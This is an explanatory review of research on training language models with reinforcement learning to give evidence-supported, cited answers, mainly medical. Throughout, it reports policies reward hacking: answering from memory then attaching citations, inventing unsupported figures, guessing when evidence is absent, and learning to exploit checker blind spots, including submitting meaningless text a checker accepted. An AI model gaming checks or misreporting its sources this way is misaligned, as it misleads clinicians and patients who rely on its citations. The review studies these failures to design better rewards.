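A failing sentence is never reinforced, because its credit is 0 and credits cannot be negative. If any sentence in the group earns credit, the mean is above 0 and every failing sentence has a negative advantage. If none does, all the advantages are 0. A supported sentence can also receive almost no reinforcement. If the sentence about beef had received p = 0.6, its credit would be 0.26, only slightly above the new mean of 0.22, so its advantage would be close to 0.

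### Results on five test sets

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B and tested each on five datasets. ASQA and RAGTruth also supplied training questions, while ClapNQ, ELI5 and ExpertQA were used only for testing. Gemma-4-31B, a language model not used in training, judged which of the sentences the models had written themselves were unsupported, and a separate checker counted the supported ones.

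The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's averages over the five test sets. The sentence reward is a simpler method that also scores sentences separately, but it has no copy test, vacuity test or graded credit.

| Training | Self-written sentences unsupported (%) | Supported self-written sentences per answer | Copy share (%) | Words | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.65 | 2.17 | 28.1 | 97 | 4.9 |
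| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.92 | 2.03 | 27.2 | 83 | 23.3 |
| Copy penalty | 0.92 | 1.22 | 6.2 | 29 | 79.7 |
| Sentence reward | 3.09 | 2.16 | 30.9 | 92 | 11.8 |
| ASC | 2.87 | 3.04 | 22.2 | 109 | 0.2 |

Across the 20 combinations of model and test set, ASC lowered the error rate of self-written sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. The number of unsupported sentences per answer also fell in 16 of the 20, so the error rate did not fall only because answers had more supported sentences.

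On each of the four models, at least one other method has a lower average error rate than ASC. Pham and colleagues set such results aside when the policy took a shortcut, meaning that its copy share, vacuous share or refusal rate was more than three points above the base model's, or its answers were less than 85% as long. The other methods took a shortcut in 55 of 60 cases, and ASC in none.

This is clearly right for the copy penalty, where the error rate is low because the model hardly answers. It's less clear for the sentence reward on Qwen3.5-4B, which copied only three points more than the base model and had an average error rate of 4.50%, compared with 5.40% for ASC. When the margin is raised from three points to ten, ASC has the lowest error rate among the remaining policies in only 8 of the 20 cases, down from 18. The case for ASC is stronger when content is also considered, because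 in 19 of the 20 cases no other method had both a lower error rate and at least as many supported self-written sentences.

Human annotators also found an improvement, but a smaller one than Gemma did. Two annotators, who didn't know which policy had written each answer, checked one random self-written sentence from each version's answer to each of 250 ELI5 questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of sentences they found unsupported fell from 33.2% before training with ASC to 24.8% after, a relative drop of 25%. Gemma's judgments for the same model and dataset showed a fall from 27.9% to 17.4%, a relative drop of 38%. Some of the difference between the two results may come from sampling, since Gemma judged every self-written sentence.

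Although ASC's answers were better supported, two language model judges rated them about equal to the base model's overall, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. The annotators preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the base model's in 12, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, neither judge preferred any of the other methods to the base model, although they had all raised the reward.

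Pham and colleagues also removed parts of ASC one at a time on Qwen3.5-9B. Without the copy test, the average copy share rose from 22.2% to 33.3%, above the base model's. Without the vacuity test, the error rate rose from 3.7% to 7.5% on ExpertQA but fell slightly on two other test sets. When the whole answer received a single advantage, the policy wrote more supported sentences but made more errors on four of the five sets.

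The evidence for the graded credit is weaker. Replacing it with a credit of 1 for any sentence above the threshold raised the error rate on all five sets. But on ASQA the increase, from 4.0% to 4.6%, was smaller than the difference between two runs of the full method (3.4% and 4.5%).

### Paraphrases, refusals and medical questions

The copy test compares words, so a light paraphrase passes. "Contact with the flakes won't pass on the disease" would count as self-written, although it takes no more understanding than copying Passage A. The policies don't seem to have exploited this much. ASC produced fewer close paraphrases than the base model in 17 of the 20 cases, and fewer of its self-written sentences had a copy share just under the threshold. Longer training might change that, because nothing in the reward discourages close paraphrasing.

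Refusals are a greater concern for medicine. A refusal earns no credit when the checker finds it unsupported or vacuous, so ASC teaches the policy to answer. When the base models refused, the judge found that the passages lacked the answer in 85% of cases. The ASC-trained policy answered most of these questions anyway, and its answers won only 32% of the judge's comparisons with the base model's refusals. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate objective for warranted refusals but have not tested the combination.

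None of the five datasets is specifically medical, no model had more than nine billion parameters, and each competing method had only one training run per model. RAGTruth includes some health questions, and one of the published examples concerns the symptoms and causes of irritable bowel syndrome. According to a passage, the exact cause is unknown, and doctors believe several factors contribute, including food intolerances. The policy trained with ASC wrote that the syndrome "can also be caused by" such factors, and Pham and colleagues count the sentence as grounded.

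The reworded sentence states a belief as fact, and a patient who read only that sentence might give up foods for no reason. The answer isn't badly misleading, because it begins by saying that the causes are unknown, but a verbatim quotation would have kept the caution.

### The case for copying

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) train models to copy more, for a similar reason. They compared the six models whose answers make up the question-answering part of RAGTruth and found fewer hallucinations in the models that copied more. A copied passage also lets a reader check the answer without a separate citation.

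In one study, researchers had a model write answers made mostly of copied sentences, then filtered these for support, relevance and fluency. They then used DPO to train smaller models to prefer the best of these answers to ordinary ones. Starting from only 365 questions with passages, they raised the smaller models' accuracy on FaithEval to 89–93%, 12 to 25 points above the best competing method.

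This part of FaithEval uses passages with deliberate falsehoods and counts an answer as correct if it follows them, so it measures how well a model follows the evidence it is given. If the test used the false Passage C, the answer counted as correct would be that psoriasis flakes cause prion disease. Long and colleagues themselves warn that copying can reproduce errors in the source.

Their results on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, are more relevant to medicine. When the experts who labelled the questions had agreed easily, accuracy was higher than with a prompt to use only the passages, rising from 75.5% to 86.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 76.8% to 84.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the experts had first disagreed, it rose from 48.9% to 51.3% for one model and fell from 46.4% to 44.9% for the other. Long and colleagues explain that ambiguous evidence may contain no sentence that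 settles the question, so there is nothing suitable to copy.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from copying. In the training data, the preferred response ended with the correct answer, and some rejected responses ended with a wrong one. When Long and colleagues left out these endings, accuracy on a general test dropped almost to that of the untrained model. Leaving out the copied responses also lowered accuracy, so copying did contribute. A competing method's responses were almost entirely copied, but only 17.9% of its longer responses on FaithEval contained the correct answer.

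A stricter approach doesn't train the answering model. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that answers clinicians' questions from patients' records. The system first selects relevant sentences from the record. A language model then writes a short template for the answer, and the software inserts the selected sentences word for word. In a public competition, the system scored 42.0, against 30.7 for the organizers' much larger baseline model. However, the competition limited answers to 75 words, so the system often had to rewrite its quotations. No clinicians tested whether the answers were useful.

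When a system copies its sentences from the retrieved passages, nearly all of them are automatically supported, so the support rate can no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. Answer quality depends instead on which sentences the system selects. By the competition's strict standard, 48.1% of the sentences the system cited were essential to the answer, and it found 56.8% of the essential ones.

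The template can also make an exact quotation misleading. In one published example, the template introduces a list of reasons for an emergency operation on a patient's aorta. The third item is a sentence from the record about how well the surgical wound is healing, so the answer presents the healing wound as a reason for the operation that caused it.

Pham and colleagues accept that some applications need verbatim quotation, and say that ordinary support rewards already produce it. Their own results make this doubtful, because although plain GRPO copied text, its 14-word answers left out many of the facts the questions asked for. A developer who wants quotations would probably do better to build them into the system, as Kovács and colleagues did, and judge the system by whether it picks the right sentences and frames them correctly.

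## Answering without using the evidence

A policy can also answer from memory, rather than from the retrieved passages, and then cite whichever passages look suitable. Sometimes the cited passage happens to contain the same statement, but it may not. For example, the policy might write "Psoriasis affects about one person in fifty" and cite Passage A, which gives no figure.

A reward for correct answers gives full reward to a right answer whether or not the policy used the evidence. The policy also chooses its own searches, so it influences what the checker will compare its claims with. It can retrieve so little that there is hardly anything to check, or so much that some passage seems to fit any claim. *MedAgent-R1* calls this the dual-control problem.

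### More correct answers, worse citations

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical questions with three search tools. One searches about 12,000 clinical guidelines and drug labels, another a database of linked facts about drugs and diseases, and the third more than 36 million PubMed abstracts. After searching, the model writes an evidence summary and then a final answer. Every claim in the summary should carry the number of a search result.

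Chen and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate 38,000 attempts that two larger models had produced together. They had kept an attempt only if its answer was correct and a checker found its claims reasonably well supported. They then continued training with GRPO on 12,000 other questions, with a reward that depended either on correctness alone or on both correctness and support.

The accuracy figures below are averages over four sets of medical questions. The fabrication rate and completeness score come from 800 questions, 200 from each set. The fabrication rate is the share of claims in the summary that cite nothing or cite evidence that doesn't entail them. Completeness is the F1 score between the policy's claims and the claims that three physicians said a good summary should contain. GPT-5.5, a language model that was not used in training, compared the policy's claims with the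 cited evidence and with the physicians' claims.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Fabrication rate (%) | Completeness (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6 | 16.5 | 65.1 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6 | 31.8 | 58.7 |
| Full reward | 75.1 | 4.7 | 82.6 |

Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy by five points and nearly doubled the fabrication rate. In a model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy similarly rose from 73.5% to 77.8% and the fabrication rate from 15.2% to 30.5%. This is reward hacking in the strict sense for a developer who mainly wants justifications a clinician can check.

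The diabetes case behind the 38% error mentioned earlier shows that "fabrication" is too strong a word for what the measure counts. The patient is a 62-year-old man who has had a heart attack, and both trained policies recommend metformin with empagliflozin. The outcome-only policy ran one search, found a guideline and wrote three claims. It cited the guideline for one claim and gave no citation number for the other two. One of these was the false claim that empagliflozin cut major cardiovascular events by 38%, which is actually the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The other, the lowest kidney function at which doctors may prescribe the drug, broadly agrees with the official label. The measure counts both as fabricated. The case clearly shows the policy answering from memory, but not attaching citations afterwards.

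Chen and colleagues say the increase occurs because guessing from memory takes less work than reading. This can't be the whole explanation, because a reward based only on correct answers doesn't penalize searching. It also does nothing to preserve the careful behavior that the policy learned by imitation. If rollouts that rely on memory are right more often, GRPO reinforces their unsupported claims along with their answers.

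### Taking the evidence away

The fabrication rate measures whether the cited text supports the claims, but not whether the policy used that text to reach its answer. To test whether it did, Chen and colleagues replaced all the search results with results for other, randomly chosen questions, keeping the number and layout the same. In another version, they replaced the text with a notice that the search had found nothing relevant.

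| Training | Accuracy with retrieved text (%) | With irrelevant text (%) | With no text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 74.6 | 69.4 | 67.8 |
| Full reward | 75.1 | 58.5 | 54.6 |

Irrelevant text lowered the fully trained policy's accuracy by 17 points but the outcome-only policy's by only 5, so the outcome-only policy barely needed the evidence it had retrieved. With no text (last column), it scored about ten points higher than the policy trained only by imitation, while with the retrieved text it scored five points higher. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made it better at answering from memory, not at using evidence.

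The exact size of the drops is uncertain. Chen and colleagues describe this as a test on the 800 questions, but the scores with retrieved text are identical to the averages over the four full question sets, so each drop may compare two different sets of questions. The contrast between the policies is probably real, because the two are almost level on the full sets but the outcome-only policy leads by 11 points with irrelevant text.

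A large drop isn't necessarily a fault, because some of the lost points could come from warranted refusals. The prompt tells the policy to state when the evidence is insufficient, and an accuracy score normally gives no credit for doing so. But the fully trained policy answers 55% of the questions correctly with no text, about twice what random guessing would give, so it still uses its memory.

### Moving a citation with four words

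Wallat and colleagues use the term "post-rationalization" for answering from memory and adding citations afterwards. To detect it, they gave Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, real search queries with five Wikipedia passages each. They then added a short phrase from the model's answer to a different passage and asked the question again. The original passage was usually still there, so a model that had used it should still cite it rather than the altered one.

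Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the phrase reappeared. Among these, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time when that passage was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but the first answer had not cited it, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

This test lacked a control for how often the model would have cited the same passage without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with this control, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The control matters most for passages that the first answer had already cited for something else. If any citation of such a passage counts, the control rate is 100%, so a high rate with the phrase added is not evidence that the phrase had an effect.

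For relevant passages that the first answer had not cited, the control rate is zero because removing the phrase restores the original input. Khan and Bhuyan found that the citation moved for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 3% on RAGTruth. These rates are far below 57%, but the model, the citation format and the rule for counting answers all differ, so it's hard to say why.

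In one of Khan and Bhuyan's examples, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon's plot summary.

They acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since that passage does contain words from the claim. They did not check by hand how often this is the case. This explanation is weak for the Joker example, because the four added words don't identify the role or the film.

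Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model. All three were rewarded for correct answers, and one also for steps in its search. None moved its citations detectably less often than the original model, and one moved them more often on RAGTruth (5.9% compared with 2.9%). The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, but not one of two or three.

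This result doesn't necessarily contradict the doubled fabrication rate in *MedAgent-R1*, because the two experiments measure different things. Khan and Bhuyan measured which passage the model cited, while the fabrication rate depends on whether the cited text entails the claim. They also gave every model the same five passages and turned off search, so their experiment can't rule out that training worsens citations when the model controls the search.

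*Beyond Correctness*, the paper that presents VERITAS, tested agents that run their own searches. A language model judged whether the reasoning after each search made proper use of the new passages. Search-R1's reasoning met this standard in 69% of cases on Natural Questions and 56% on HotpotQA, which requires combining several passages. A version trained with an additional format reward answered about as accurately, but its reasoning met the standard in only 24% of cases on both datasets. It often issued the next query without discussing what it had just retrieved.

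Training with VERITAS's small reward for proper use of the evidence raised the average score over seven test sets from 61% to 70%, and exact match from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same small model produced both the reward and the 61% and 70% scores, so the modest gain in exact match is more independent evidence.

### Paying for accuracy only when every claim passes

The full reward in *MedAgent-R1* makes payment for a correct answer depend on the citations:

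R = r_acc × gate + 0.5 × r_faith + 0.2 × r_valid + 0.1 × r_concise

The first term, r_acc, is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To compute r_faith, a checker estimates the probability that each search result cited for a claim entails that claim. The highest probability is the claim's score, and a claim without a citation scores 0. If every claim scores above 0.7, r_faith is the average of the scores. Otherwise, it is −0.5. The gate is 1 when r_faith is positive and 0 otherwise.

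The other two terms concern retrieval. The first, r_valid, is the share of searches that return something relevant to the query. The second, r_concise, falls from 0 to −1 as the number of searches rises to eight. If we leave out these two terms and assume a probability of 1 for every supported claim, the rewards are as follows.

| Answer | Reward with the gate | Reward without the gate |
|---|---|---|
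| Correct, every claim supported | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, every claim supported | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, at least one claim unsupported | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Wrong, at least one claim unsupported | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 | −0.25 |

Without the gate, a correct answer with unsupported claims earns more than a wrong answer with good citations. With the gate, it earns less.

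Chen and colleagues also trained versions of the model with parts of this reward removed. The fabrication rate was 4.7% with the full reward, 12.8% without the gate, and 28.5% with both the gate and r_faith removed. Accuracy was between 74.8% and 75.1% in all three, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen almost no difference.

The gate alone is not enough. When Chen and colleagues kept it but reduced the weight of r_faith from 0.5 to 0.1, completeness was 65.3, almost the same as before reinforcement learning. Completeness was 74.2 when they removed the gate and kept the weight at 0.5. Raising the weight to 1.0 improved completeness to 86.2, but accuracy fell to 74.1% and the policy hedged more.

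Like the all-or-nothing reward that Wang and colleagues used, the gate could encourage the policy to write a single safe claim. The completeness score suggests that the policy usually wrote more than that. If the physicians listed five claims and the policy wrote only one of them, its F1 would be 0.33, far below the average of 0.83.

Less obviously, r_faith covers only the evidence summary. In the diabetes example, the outcome-only policy repeated the false 38% in its final answer, where neither r_faith nor the fabrication rate would count it. A policy trained with the gate could therefore keep unsupported figures out of its summary but still put one in its answer.

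### Whether medicine wants this order

The gated reward scores a wrong answer with supported claims 0.75 higher than a correct answer with an unsupported claim. This is reasonable if a clinician reads the sources before acting. She can notice that a cited guideline concerns a different group of patients and reject the recommendation. If the recommendation is right but its justification comes from the model's memory, she may trust a false figure, such as the 38% reduction, and monitor the patient less closely.

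The order also means a policy loses less reward by reporting that the evidence doesn't settle a question. If it summarises what it found accurately and then declines to choose an answer, it earns 0.5, more than it would for a lucky guess with an invented justification. However, a guess after the same accurate summary earns at least 0.5, and 1.5 if it is right, so the reward still favours guessing over declining.

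For a patient who won't read the sources, the order is harder to defend. Good citations may make wrong advice more convincing. The reward also doesn't depend on how harmful a wrong answer is, so recommending a slightly inferior skin cream counts the same as recommending a fatal dose. If the policy correctly tells a patient with severe chest pain to call an ambulance, one uncited claim in its summary lowers the reward to −0.25, the same as for telling him to wait until Monday.

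A developer could soften the gate by giving part of the accuracy credit, g, when a claim fails. A correct answer with an unsupported claim then earns g − 0.25, which equals the 0.5 for a wrong but supported answer when g is 0.75. The wrong but supported answer scores higher only if g is below 0.75, which is the order Chen and colleagues chose. The right value probably differs between a tool for specialists and a public chatbot.

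In the experiments, the strict gate did not make answers less accurate. The fully trained policy also scored higher on safety than the outcome-only policy (64.5 versus 51.3) in 1,000 patient consultations from HealthBench, although their accuracy scores there were close (66.5 and 65.8). However, GPT-5.5 assigned the scores and may have favoured answers that displayed their sources.

### Retrieving too little or too much

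The clearest report of a policy that stopped retrieving comes from customer support, not medicine. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes an agent trained on an F1 score for its claims. The agent nearly stopped using the company's knowledge base, answered from memorised patterns and hallucinated more. The developers added the reward

r_ret = 0.2 × p × q

where q is the share of the relevant sections that the agent retrieved and p is the precision of its answer, which unsupported claims reduce. If the agent retrieves every relevant section, it gains 0.18 at a precision of 0.9 but only 0.08 at 0.4. Retrieval of relevant sections increased, and hallucinations fell modestly.

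*MedAgent-R1* sets r_faith to −0.5 when there is no evidence, which penalises a policy that never searches but doesn't require a thorough search. A policy that finds one guideline and makes one well-supported claim about it passes the gate, even if the question also calls for a trial result and a check on kidney function.

A policy may also keep searching but answer even when the searches find nothing useful. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested this on general questions whose evidence had been deleted. Before training with the Search-R1 method, Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 47% of them. Within 100 training steps, this rate fell to between 3% and 14%, depending on the run. The reward was exact match, so the model had an incentive to guess whenever a guess might be right.

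Khan and Bhuyan found the reverse when they gave the models fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of their questions from Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model. They suspect that an agent trained to search again will say "I don't know" when it can't. If so, a developer who turns off search to simplify a test may overestimate how often the agent declines in normal use.

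Outcome rewards can also lead to more searching. *SAAS* reports that a policy trained on such a reward searched more and more, even for questions it could answer from memory, and often kept searching after it had found enough evidence. The extra searching wastes time, but it is a way to exploit a support reward only if the added results make unsupported claims look supported.

That could happen in *MedAgent-R1* because a claim's score is the highest among the results it cites. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 5% of irrelevant results. A claim that cites one irrelevant result passes 5% of the time, but one that cites eight passes 34% of the time if the errors are independent. The penalty for searching is too small to prevent this by itself. Ignoring r_valid, going from two searches to eight lowers the reward by 0.075, while passing the gate adds 1.75 to the reward for a correct answer.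 For a correct answer, the extra searches raise the expected reward if they increase the chance of passing by more than about four percentage points.

Over-retrieval is a plausible way to exploit this reward, but there is little sign that the policy learned to do it. The policy averaged 2.8 searches per question, and training without the search penalty raised the fabrication rate only from 4.7% to 5.8%.

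Efforts to prevent needless searches can encourage answering from memory again. *HiPRAG* (2025) sends each search query to the policy as an ordinary question and labels the search redundant if the policy gives an equivalent answer without searching. It also labels a search as missing if the policy relied on memory for a step and got the content wrong. These rules make sense when only the answer matters, but in medicine, looking up a fact that the policy can state correctly from memory can still be worthwhile because it gives the clinician a source to check.

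### Rewarding reliance itself

Chen and colleagues concede that their method can ensure that the cited evidence supports a decision, but not that the evidence influenced it. A policy could choose a drug from memory, search for a guideline that recommends it, cite the guideline accurately and earn the full reward of 1.5. Because it would be searching for agreement, it could miss a newer guideline that advises against the drug. The replacement test suggests that the trained policy depends on evidence more than such a policy would, but the reward does not require it to.

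*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) rewards reliance on retrieved text more directly. After each search, it compares the probability of the policy's next reasoning and search query with the retrieved text visible and with it masked, and gives a higher reward when the visible text raises that probability. This needs no extra rollout or separate judge. However, a sentence copied from a passage is usually much more probable when the passage is visible, so the reward could encourage copying.

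*Search-G1* (2026) estimates how much an answer depends on the evidence by measuring how sensitive the answer is to deleting that evidence. It also favours a direct answer when it estimates that the policy could have answered without searching. In tests on short general questions over Wikipedia, the method's answers depended more on evidence, and it searched less. Its developers warn that the measure may partly reflect the policy's reaction to the unusual input that deletion creates. The preference for direct answers is a drawback in medicine, because a direct answer has no passage supporting it.

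Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their test as a penalty during training. A program would insert a phrase from the policy's answer into an uncited passage, run the policy again and lower the reward if the citation moved. They have not trained a policy this way. A policy might learn to avoid the penalty by recognising phrases that don't fit the surrounding text, while still answering from memory.

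## Claims that the checker wrongly accepts

A policy also earns reward when the checker mistakenly labels an unsupported claim as entailed. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a paper on testing checkers before training, calls this a silent false positive. Most of the shortcuts described so far would work even if the checker never made a mistake.

### How a good checker becomes a bad reward

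Suppose the evidence supports 80% of a policy's claims. The checker accepts 95% of the supported claims and 10% of the unsupported ones, so it reports a support rate of

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.78

and its verdicts are right for 94% of the claims. Now suppose the checker has a blind spot, a kind of unsupported claim that it accepts 90% of the time. If training shifts all the policy's unsupported claims to this kind, the checker reports

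0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.94

True support is still 80%, and the checker is now right about only 78% of the claims.

A test before training could easily miss the blind spot. If such claims make up 1% of the unsupported claims in the test set, they raise the measured false-positive rate only from 10% to 10.8%. Using the known error rates to correct the reported 94% doesn't help either, because it gives an estimate of true support of (0.94 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 99%.

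GRPO can find the blind spot without anyone aiming for it, as long as a few rollouts contain such claims by chance.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of checker errors, mostly in mathematics and code. They conclude that random errors mostly slow training, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger can make training stall or collapse. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another, researchers made a checker accept any answer that contained a certain word, and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When a planted fault worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, so a policy won't learn to exploit every blind spot.

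### False positives that grew during training

The closest medical evidence comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using a list of criteria for each question instead of evidence passages. They used GPT-4o-mini to check which criteria an answer met in some runs, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others.

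Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the checker's newly credited criteria that three stronger models all rejected.

| Checker and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits rejected during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
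| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weaker checker made about twice as many false positives as the stronger one in medicine, and almost four times as many in science. During training, it gave about seven times as many credits that the three models rejected. The test before training therefore seems to have understated the difference, though the comparison is rough because the earlier figures rely on a majority vote of the three models and the later ones on a unanimous vote.

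The weaker checker's reward kept rising after the three models' scores had levelled off, so the policy was still gaining from wrong credits. The share of wrong credits may also have risen partly because the policy had stopped making genuine improvements. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with the weaker checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger checker kept improving. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once, although two larger policies showed the same pattern.

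A checker can become easier to exploit as its test scores improve. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to compare mathematics answers with a reference, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. When they trained a policy with this checker, the reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o's scores for the policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit meaningless text that the checker accepted. The policy trained with the original, less accurate checker did not learn to do this, though that checker was also easy to fool in direct tests. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the original checker's faults.

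False positives don't always increase during training. Gupta and Joshi review a study of faulty software tests in which false positives inflated the reward but did not increase over 800 training steps.

### Shared words and negation

NLI models have long tended to accept claims that reuse the evidence's words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, gave four models pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". All four scored well on a standard NLI test, but when the second sentence reused words from the first without following from it, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, while guessing would give 50%. Their training data contained 2,158 pairs in which shared words went with entailment and only 261 in which they didn't.

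A checker with this habit would accept "Prion diseases cause misfolded proteins" on the strength of Passage B, which states the reverse.

Those models are now old, but *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports that NLI models can still give high entailment scores to meaningless sentences that share words with the premise. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six automatic checkers on summaries. All six did worse when surface features such as word overlap were misleading. With most of them, adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary raised its score, often by as much as correcting the fault did. If each claim is scored separately, added sentences don't change the verdict on a false claim, but they can still raise the average score.

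The evidence on negation points more to wrong rejections. Ramprasad and Wallace found that two checkers, MiniCheck and UniEval, often lowered a summary's score when a harmless rewording added a "not". McCoy and colleagues explain that "not" is common in the contradicted examples of standard training sets, so a model can learn to treat the word as a sign of contradiction. Such a checker might reject "Eating the flakes does not cause disease" even if a passage said that the flakes were harmless to eat. The policy could then earn more reward by leaving out warnings and denials, which medical answers often need.

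### Dose, population and strength of evidence

Small changes of wording can matter a great deal in medicine. Suppose the evidence consists of this passage:

> Passage D (constructed): In one small trial, adults who took 10 mg of the drug a day had less itching.

None of the claims below follows from it.

| What changed | Constructed claim |
|---|---|
| Dose | Adults who took 100 mg of the drug a day had less itching. |
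| Population | Children who took 10 mg of the drug a day had less itching. |
| Strength of evidence | Adults who take 10 mg of the drug a day will have less itching. |

The first two claims each contain only one word or number that isn't in the passage, so a checker that relies on shared words would probably accept them.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits by cause, though they did not count errors of dose or population separately. In 32.9%, the answer met only one part of a criterion that had several. For example, an answer that names only the drug could pass a criterion that asks for a drug and its dose. In another 21.1%, the checker matched only the broad topic, and in 16.6% it gave credit despite a missing reason, contrast or qualifier. The proportions hardly differed between the two checkers. These figures can't serve as error rates for a support checker, which has to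 determine whether a passage contains everything a claim asserts, not whether an answer contains everything a criterion requires.

*Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* describes how NLI, applied to everyday stories, can treat something a person only reported or expected as something that happened. A medical checker with this fault would accept an answer that overstates the evidence by turning "doctors believe" into a plain fact, as in the irritable bowel syndrome answer that Pham and colleagues counted as grounded.

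### Judges that respond to wording

Some developers use a general language model as the checker, or judge. These judges can accept text because it sounds like a good answer. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted formulaic text with no content 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. Huang and colleagues found that some judges also accepted wrong answers that included confident statements that the answer was correct.

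Results depend heavily on the exact wording of the misleading text, so a judge that passes one such test may still fail another. With the texts that Huang and colleagues used, the average rate for Qwen2.5-72B was only 1.2%.

A judge may also use its own knowledge instead of the evidence. Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini source texts that they expected to contradict what it had learned in training. The model scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for the equivalent mistake when the sources were accurate. If a medical guideline changes after the policy and the judge have both learned the old advice, the policy may repeat that advice and the judge may accept it, even though the retrieved guideline contradicts it.

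### Exact rules and the citation project

Exact rules are harder to exploit. When Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on mathematics, more than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, although the checkers rejected about 14% of correct answers on average. However, a rule usually covers only a narrow part of what the developers want.

Goyal (2026), in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a Stanford course project, shows this in a small medical experiment. Goyal trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer medical questions with references that exist. The model had no search step and had to recall references from memory. A program looked up each one in two scholarly databases, and the reward was

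R = (real references − 2 × fabricated references) / all references − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation)

An answer with no references earned −1. At the best point in training, 76.7% of the references on 40 test questions were fabricated, down from 85.5%.

In a separate test of 47 references, the program accepted no fabricated ones, which is encouraging but weak evidence. It accepted 35 of the 47, so at most 12 were fabricated. A program that accepts 22% of fabricated references would still reject all 12 about one time in twenty. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* similarly warns that the false-positive rate of zero in its own tests applies only to the cases tested.

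The policy learned to cite well-known journals and papers more often, which helped on many questions. But when asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, it cited famous papers on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, whereas the untrained model had cited a study on the liver. Goyal attributes this to a reward that checks whether cited papers exist but not whether they are relevant. This question got worse by the largest margin of the 40, so the off-topic papers apparently didn't earn more reward here. The policy had probably carried over a habit that earned reward on other questions.

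Goyal ran six checks and concluded that the overall gain was not reward hacking, but none of the checks tested relevance. The project used only one test set and one random seed, so it can't show how common the drift is.

### A stronger checker

The medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues are good evidence that a stronger checker reduces false positives, though it didn't eliminate them and cost much more to run. A stronger checker also can't correct for qualities that the reward leaves out. The three stronger models preferred the trained policy's medical answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

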